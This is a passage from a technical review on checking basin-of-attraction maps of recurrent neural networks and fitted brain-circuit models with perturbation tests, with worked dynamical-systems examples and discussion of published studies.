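The attractor may also contain states with different outputs. Suppose the state circles at a constant rate and the decision is the sign of cos θ at a fixed time, where θ is the state's angle. A push that advances θ by half a turn reverses the decision, although the state never leaves its basin. Reading the output at several times reveals this, because the pushed and unpushed runs both keep alternating between the two decisions.

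When two attractors produce the same decision, the hidden state can cross a real basin boundary without flipping the output. Recording the final state and the output separately shows whether the map of basins was wrong about the basins themselves or only about which decision each one produces.

### Boundaries that move with the input

If mismatches appear only under some inputs, or only when the push comes at certain times, the boundary may be moving. A simple case is dx/dt = x − x³ + b(t), where b is an input that changes over time. Near the boundary x³ is small, so the equation is roughly dx/dt = x + b(t). Solving it shows that x eventually grows in the positive direction if it starts above

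x*(t) = −∫ b(r)·e^−(r−t) dr

with the integral running from t onwards. The boundary at time t therefore depends on the input still to come, and input that arrives soon counts for more than input that arrives late.

Suppose that b is −0.3 for one unit of time and zero otherwise. The boundary at the time of the push is at about 0.19 if this pulse begins just after the push, and at about 0.03 if it begins two units later. From x = 1, the crossing sizes are 0.81 and 0.97, so a push of 0.9 flips the decision only when the pulse follows immediately. A map made for zero input predicts a crossing size of 1 in both cases.

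When the input keeps changing, the state may never come to rest, so the attractors also need a new definition. Ceni and colleagues, in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, replace resting states with stable responses. A stable response is a sequence of states that the network converges to when it starts from a nearby state and receives the same input. The echo index is the number of stable responses that coexist.

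Their example of a task that needs several responses is addition modulo N, where the network adds up incoming numbers and keeps the remainder after division by N. With N = 3, a network that starts at 1 and receives 2 and then 2 should output 0 and then 2. If a push changes the starting 1 to a 2, the outputs should be 1 and then 0. Neither run settles, but the pushed one stays one ahead of the other (counting 0 as one more than 2). A crossing test of such a network therefore has to compare sequences of outputs.

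The echo index can change with the input while the weights stay the same. Ceni and colleagues prove that large enough inputs reduce it to 1, so the network's eventual state no longer depends on where it started. In their networks, each unit keeps a share 1 − α of its old value and adds α times a squashed sum of its inputs. A large input pushes that sum onto the flat part of the squashing function, where the rest of the state has almost no influence. The difference between two runs with different starting states then shrinks to about 1 − α of its size at each step. With α = 0.5, about a thousandth of it is left after ten steps.

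A map of the attractors made without input could correctly show two, even if no push has a lasting effect while a large input continues. To check, the analyst can start the network from many states, give every run the same input sequence and count how many distinct paths remain. If all the runs converge to a single path, that would explain why no push causes a lasting flip.

Holding the input constant is the simplest way to test whether a changing input moves the boundary. If the predicted and observed flips then agree, the map was right for that input and needs to be extended to others. If the outcome still depends on when the push comes, the input isn't moving the boundary. The output may instead be read before the state settles, as in the linear chain described earlier, which has no basins.

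### Maps taken from fitted models

For a brain circuit, the analyst doesn't know the update rule and has to map the basins of a model fitted to recordings. A mismatch can come from the map or from the model, and a crossing test on the model distinguishes between them. If the map predicts the model's flips but not the circuit's, the mismatch comes from the model, and refining the map won't fix it.

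Fitting is risky because sparse data can be consistent with many kinds of dynamics, as Miller (2016) points out in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated circuits whose mechanism they knew. Two circuits added up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity drives the next and none sustains itself.

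They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a five-variable linear model to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well and looked like line attractors. Researchers commonly score this with log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants, and have taken values above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest direction decayed more than 64 times as slowly as the next, but the chain itself had no such slow direction.

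Two units are enough to reproduce the error. Take the miniature chain from the section on trained networks:

dx/dt = −x + 10y

dy/dt = −y

Suppose independent white noise of strength 1 drives both units, and the analyst records only x. The chain strongly amplifies the noise in y as it passes to x, which gives x a variance of 25.5. The analyst fits a one-unit model, dx/dt = −r·x, with noise of the same strength. The model's variance is 1/(2r), so it matches the recording only if r = 1/51. The model therefore has a time constant of 51, although a push on x in the real chain fades with a time constant of 1.

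For comparison, take two units that excite each other:

dx/dt = −x + 0.49(x + y)

dy/dt = −y + 0.49(x + y)

This circuit is an approximate line attractor, because x + y decays with a time constant of 50. The variance of x is 12.75, so the same fit gives a time constant of 25.5.

| Circuit | Longest time constant, true | Longest time constant, fitted to x alone |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward chain | 1 | 51 |
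| Approximate line attractor | 50 | 25.5 |

A single push on x shows that the chain is not a line attractor, even though, judged by x alone, it looks more like one than the real line attractor does. Two time units after the push, the model fitted to the chain retains 96% of the displacement, while the chain retains 14%.

Qian and colleagues attribute the error to the small size of the fitted model. A long chain can hold a memory for a long time, but a model with few variables can do so only if at least one of them decays slowly. Researchers tend to make this problem worse by choosing the fewest variables that explain most of the variance.

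A model fitted to a few neurons is more likely to show a false line attractor than to miss a real one. For circuits with symmetric connections, Qian and colleagues prove that such a fit doesn't overestimate the longest time constant, and that it recovers a line attractor if the real one is close enough to perfect. A slow direction in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence for a line attractor, since both kinds of circuit produce it, and its absence would be stronger evidence against one. The two-unit examples also suggest an easy way to check existing recordings by leaving out some neurons and fitting again. Dropping y lengthens the chain's apparent time constant and shortens that of the real line attractor.

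Models fitted to nonlinear circuits can be wrong in ways that matter more for a crossing test. Qian and colleagues found fitted models with stable fixed points and repeating cycles that the original network lacked. All four fitting methods they tried produced the wrong attractors, and adding units to stand in for unrecorded neurons didn't solve the problem. A false fixed point has a false basin, so the map would predict flips to a decision that the circuit can't hold.

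These results don't refute the line attractors that researchers have reported in real brains. Nair, Karigo and colleagues inferred theirs from a fitted model in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), and wrote that a definitive test would need to perturb the neural activity. Vinograd and colleagues have since begun that test with the light-stimulation experiments described earlier.

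### A partial fit that predicted a new disturbance

An earlier simulation gave a more encouraging result. In *CORNN*, Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023) introduced a fast method for fitting recurrent networks to recordings and tried it on a simulated network of 5,000 units that had learned to respond after a set time. They recorded only 500 units, and the fitted model used somewhat different equations and time constants that were off by 10% on average. They then gave both networks a small distracting input that was absent from the training data. The fitted network reproduced the original's activity and output, including the return to the normal path, even though its connection weights matched the original's poorly.

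This is compatible with the findings of Qian and colleagues, who mostly studied circuits without such an attractor. The network in the CORNN experiment had one, and a fitting method biased towards attractors will do well on such a network. When Qian and colleagues applied the CORNN method to 5% of a network without a repeating cycle, it produced a cycle. Other methods did so even at 10%, the share recorded in the CORNN experiment. The distractor was also small, so the experiment tested whether activity returns after a disturbance, not how large a push would prevent the return. Dinc and colleagues caution that claims about attractors need direct experimental tests.

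The number of neurons needed to reconstruct a circuit's dynamics accurately depends on the circuit. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an idealised case in which the analyst knows the circuit's equations and the weights of every recorded neuron. Even then, the reconstructed dynamics can differ greatly from the true ones if the recording covers very few neurons.

### Full recordings can mislead too

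Recording every neuron doesn't guarantee correct predictions either. In *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, Zhang (2025) trained a 200-unit network on a delayed decision task, then trained several "twins" to copy the activity of all 200 units. The twins matched the original network almost perfectly in normal trials, but their activity diverged drastically from the original's when both received identical pushes.

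The worked example shows how this can happen. If y is zero throughout normal activity, x follows dx/dt = x − x³ and the recordings contain no information about the influence of y. A model with its boundary at x + ky = 0 therefore fits equally well for any k. From (1, 0), all these models correctly predict a crossing size of 1 along x. Along y, the true crossing size is 0.5, but the models predict 1/|k|, with the direction of the push depending on the sign of k, or no crossing if k = 0.

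Zhang's twins did agree with the original when the pushes followed a small set of shared connection patterns that drive the task activity. The recordings had determined those patterns, though not the full set of connections, so it is sensible to start a crossing test of a fitted model with such pushes. They can't show whether the model is right in other directions, including low-variance ones like those that flipped the choice in the networks fitted to mouse cortex.

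Agreement between separately fitted models may also be less reassuring than it seems. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a standard simulated nerve cell and tested whether they recovered its hidden variables and dynamics. Adding more current branches made the fitted descriptions more alike but did not establish that they had captured the dynamics.

### Constraining the model with wiring or with pushes

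Knowing the wiring can rule out some wrong models. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares two models of a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons depends on input from another. The unconstrained model largely failed to capture this input and relied on false feedback within the receiving group, much as the one-unit model above replaced the input from y with slow decay. After a push to an extreme state, it oscillated, but the simulated circuit did not. The other model was given which connections exist between the two groups, but not their strengths, and it followed the circuit's true response closely.

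Experiments on monkeys support the same conclusion. Qian and colleagues describe work by O'Shea, Duncker and others, who used light to disturb the motor cortex. Fitted models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict the response, but models restricted to a few connection patterns captured the rapid return to normal activity.

The pushes can also serve as training data. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) fits models to recordings made during stimulation and sets out conditions under which the fit identifies the dynamics. In recordings from electrodes inside the human skull, stimulation swamps the channels at the stimulated sites, so the fit leaves those channels out. One condition is that, for every set of excluded channels, the data also include periods without stimulation. An experimenter who uses some pushes for fitting has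 to use others for the crossing test.

Under these conditions, the fit recovers the hidden state only up to an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch, rotate or skew the space. The transformation maps basins to basins but changes lengths and angles. A crossing size of 0.4 in the model therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed size in the brain, and the shortest push in the model may not be the shortest in the circuit. The transformation preserves proportions along a straight line, so if the model's boundary lies 40% of the way from one state to another, the circuit's boundary should lie 40% of the way between the corresponding states. An experimenter can test that prediction without knowing the transformation's scale.

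## Does a passed test show that the network decides this way?

A passed crossing test shows that the network's basins are where the map places them, at least where the analyst pushed, but not that the network uses those basins to do its task. In ordinary trials, the state might never cross the boundary, or the network might produce its answer long before the state settles. The analyst also has to study ordinary trials to check for these possibilities.

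### Is the test circular?

The analyst computes the most independent maps from the network's own update rule F and checks them by running F. If the calculation is accurate, the predictions must come true whatever the network is for. The loss that Dabholkar and Barak use to train ψ contains neither the task nor the correct answers, and their method also worked on the model of gut bacteria, which has no task.

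The test can still fail, because some networks have no boundary to find, such as the linear chain described earlier. But a network can also have a boundary that plays no part in its answers. Take the three-attractor system from the previous section:

dx/dt = −x(x² − 0.25)(x² − 1)

The network's attractors are −1, 0 and +1, and its basin boundaries are −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose a cue sets x to ±0.3 and the network answers one unit of time later with the sign of x. By then x has shrunk to about ±0.26, but its sign hasn't changed, so the answer is right. Both cues leave the state in the basin of 0, and the network would answer just as well without the outer attractors. A correct map of the basins would still predict where the state settles after any push.

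### Ordinary inputs, noise and errors

The best reply to the circularity objection is to add tests in which the network's state must cross the boundary without the analyst pushing it. In the example above, recording the state after each cue would be enough, because the map assigns both answers to the same basin. In a flip-flop network, by contrast, such recordings should show the state crossing the predicted boundary when, and only when, a pulse changes the memory.

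The analyst can also vary the strength of the input, as Sussillo and Barak did, but first predict the strength needed to push the state across the basin boundary. For dx/dt = x − x³ − p, a pulse lasting one unit of time moves the state from +1 past 0 only if its strength p is above about 1.26. Weaker pulses should leave the memory intact.

The predicted effect of noise does depend on the attractors' pull. When the two-attractor system dx/dt = x − x³ and the passive store dx/dt = 0 both start at x = 1 and run for 100 units of time under white noise of strength 0.3, x ends up negative in about 8% of runs of the two-attractor system and about 37% of runs of the store. Lowering the noise strength to 0.2 reduces the store's errors only to about 31%, but reduces the two-attractor system's errors to less than 0.01%. The two-attractor system makes fewer errors because the noise has to push the state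 to the boundary against the attractor's pull, which the store lacks.

The network's natural errors can also help test whether basins decide its answers. If they do, the state should be in the wrong basin before the network answers wrongly. Errors made from the correct basin would point to some other cause, such as noise in the output. The analyst has to use the boundary for that trial's input, since an input can also cause an error by moving the boundary.

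### States the network never visits

A displacement may put the network in a state that it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common when researchers alter activations. It can happen even if every number in the altered state comes from a natural state, meaning one that the network reaches by itself. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). Then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc.

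Some of these departures are harmless because the altered directions don't affect the rest of the network. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. In their example, the summed output of three rectified units is positive for class A and zero for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state makes the sum positive and flips the decision. For one of the two class B states, the whole effect comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

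When Grant and colleagues move the altered state back to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the flip disappears. They take this to confirm that the flip depended on leaving the natural range. But the check may be too strict. In their example, the nearest mixture is the average of the two natural class A states, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A. The other class B state flips through a unit that natural class A states also use, yet it also loses its flip under this check.

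In a recurrent network, a push that causes a flip through a hidden pathway can still move the state into the other basin, and a correct map would predict that flip. But the state then crosses a part of the boundary that has no role in ordinary decisions.

Starting from states recorded in real trials reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the push can still move the network into a state it doesn't reach in ordinary trials. Replacing the full hidden state with one recorded in another trial avoids the problem. But if the network has no noise and the later inputs are the same, it will repeat the rest of that other trial. The closer the pushes stay to ordinary activity, the more the test just checks the map on ordinary trials.

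A good compromise is to push only in directions that the inputs can produce, with pulses of ordinary size. Several small pulses can move the state across a boundary when one would not be enough. In the two-variable worked example, where s = x + 2y decides the outcome, a single downward push on y from (1, 0) has to exceed 0.5 to cross the boundary. Pushes of 0.2, made one time unit apart, each lower s by 0.4, and s only partly recovers in between. The tenth push takes s below zero, across the boundary. A network that receives such a series of pulses in normal use can therefore reach the boundary.

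Grant and colleagues also warn of changes that appear only in some contexts. A displaced state may return to its attractor under one sequence of inputs and move to a different one under another, so they recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

### Is distance from visited states a good guide?

Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones. For a crossing test, the analyst could measure the distance from each displaced state to the nearest state recorded in an ordinary trial, and report the map's accuracy separately for near and far states. A map that is accurate only far from ordinary activity would provide little evidence about how the network makes ordinary decisions.

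However, a short distance doesn't guarantee that the network reached its answer in the usual way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all of the test prompts, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find out which interventions depended on them. They then tested whether distance could identify which successful interventions had worked through a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns. These scores are below chance because the successes that used the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change to the hidden state change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger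 one.

A check on later activity did better. They kept each later unit within the range it showed in natural runs that gave the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed single units out of their normal range, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

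Their models are not recurrent, but an analyst could adapt the check by limiting each unit's activity to its ordinary range for the first few steps after a push. If the push then no longer flips the decision, the original flip probably depended on activity outside that range.

Searching for the most effective intervention made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained a search to find the direction that best changed the answer, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task went mainly through the more visible kind of planted pathway. A search for the shortest push across a separatrix could likewise find a stretch of boundary that ordinary activity never approaches. Liu and Chen's pathways were artificial, though, and in unmodified models standard interventions hardly relied on units outside their normal range.

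### Mechanisms that imitate basins

Mechanisms in which basins don't affect the decision can also produce clusters of states and sudden changes of answer. The table compares what should happen under each mechanism after a push towards the other answer.

| Mechanism | When the network answers | After a long wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two attractors | The state is back at its attractor or has moved to the other one | No further change |
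| Slow drift | Most of the push remains | The state reaches whichever resting state the drift leads to |
| Limit cycle | The answer depends on the time of the reading | The state repeats the same cycle, ahead of or behind an unpushed run |
| Noise-driven switching around one fixed point | Either answer, depending on the noise | With noise, no trace of the push remains. Without noise, the state reaches the fixed point |

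### Slow drift

A continuous attractor is an unbroken set of resting states, such as the line attractor described earlier. A network can use one to store any value in a range, as *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) explains.

Almost any small change to the network's weights destroys a perfect continuous attractor. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows that the state still moves quickly onto nearly the same line or ring, but then drifts slowly along it. In one example, a line of resting states collapses either to a single attractor or to two attractors with a saddle between them. In a model of how fruit flies track their heading, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points on the ring.

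These attractors and boundaries are real, so a crossing test can pass, but the memory doesn't depend on them. Compare dx/dt = x − x³ with a version that runs a hundred times more slowly:

dx/dt = 0.01·(x − x³)

Both systems have the same attractors, the same boundary at 0 and the same crossing size of 1 from +1, so a crossing test that waits for every run to settle cannot distinguish them. But suppose the network has to answer 10 units of time after a push from 1 to 0.5. The faster system will be back at 1, while the slower one will have reached only 0.54, which makes it almost a passive store of the pushed value over the length of a trial.

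The analyst should therefore measure both how much of a small push remains when the network answers and where the state finally settles. Ságodi and colleagues also show that the average memory error can't exceed the elapsed time multiplied by the highest speed along the line or ring. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports top speeds of roughly 0.001 to 0.0001 in networks trained to remember where to move the eyes. At 0.001, the average error after 100 units of time would be at most 0.1, wherever the attractors are.

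### Limit cycles

Two networks can also behave alike throughout a trial but differently afterwards. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained over 35,000 networks on short-term memory tasks. In the main task, a cue indicated which of two responses to give, and the network had to wait through a delay before giving it.

They found two mechanisms, which they illustrate with small networks that only had to delay a response. In one, the state moves slowly through a region of slow points, which delays the response, and then comes to rest. In the other, the state follows a limit cycle, a loop that it repeats forever, and the network responds whenever the state passes through a certain part of the loop. The outputs matched during the trial. When the run continued past the trial, the first kind stayed at rest and the second kept repeating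 its response.

Longer delays, higher learning rates (larger weight changes at each training step) and a period after the response in which the output had to return to zero all made networks more likely to learn limit cycles. In the main task, no networks trained with this period developed the slow-point mechanism. In the simpler task, even 30 milliseconds of it made most networks learn limit cycles.

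Kurtkaya and colleagues explain the effect of the delay with simplified models, in which training fails above a critical learning rate. This rate falls with the fourth or fifth power of the delay for slow points, but only with the second or third power for limit cycles. Doubling the delay therefore divides the critical rate by 16 to 32 for slow points and by 4 to 8 for limit cycles. Training time also mattered, since in one network a line of slow points formed first and a limit cycle later replaced it.

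To sort so many networks, they kept each one running after the trial and measured how much its activity varied. They classified those that had learned the task as limit cycles if the standard deviation was at least 0.1, and as slow points otherwise. This rule separates networks whose activity keeps changing from those whose activity settles, but it can't distinguish slow points from ordinary attractors.

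A crossing test also runs the network past the end of the trial, where training may not have constrained its behavior, so the state it settles into may have played no role in the answer. In a network with a limit cycle, a push along the loop can reverse the answer read at a fixed time without moving the state out of its basin, as in the earlier example of a circling state.

### Switching around a single fixed point

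In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the statistics of a hidden Markov model's outputs, using fresh random input at every step. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few discrete states, each with its own probabilities of producing different outputs. Each trained network had only one attractor, although one might expect it to have one for each state of the model.

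With the random input switched off, activity from every tested starting state converged to the same fixed point. With it on, the state followed closed orbits, moving slowly through some regions and quickly between them. Each slow region favoured a different output, so a plot of the hidden states showed clusters that looked like separate attractors.

In a network trained on a two-state process, two groups of three neurons, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, started the switches between clusters, one group for each direction. They were silent while the hidden state stayed in a cluster and came close to their firing threshold as the state moved towards the edge. Two larger groups of neurons accumulated the random input, and each excited one set of kick neurons and inhibited the other. Once enough input had built up, the kick neurons fired and drove the state to the other cluster.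 After that point, changing the random input made little difference to the path.

Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in its current cluster, as did removing the random input to the larger group that drove them. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or that input made the state overshoot the other cluster. These results are good evidence that the kick neurons cause the switches. The trapping doesn't show that each cluster is an attractor in the unaltered network, because silencing the kick neurons also removed the circulating dynamics and returned the network to a regime with a single fixed point.

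A crossing test at zero input would pass here, but it would not explain the switching. The correct map has one basin, so it predicts that no push will change the final state, and that prediction should hold. The switching happens only under random input, which the test leaves out.

Pushing the state while the random input is on also fails to show whether the network has two attractors. The two-state process switches with a probability of 5% at each step. If the network matches this rate, a push into the other cluster initially raises the probability of being there by 100 percentage points, but the difference falls to about 12 points after 20 steps and 0.5 after 50. The effect would fade just as quickly in a network with two true attractors and enough random input to switch between them at the same rate. To tell these networks apart, the analyst has to switch the random input off while the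 state is in each cluster in turn. With two attractors, the state would stay in whichever cluster it occupied, but in the networks that Torre and colleagues trained, it moves to the same fixed point from both.
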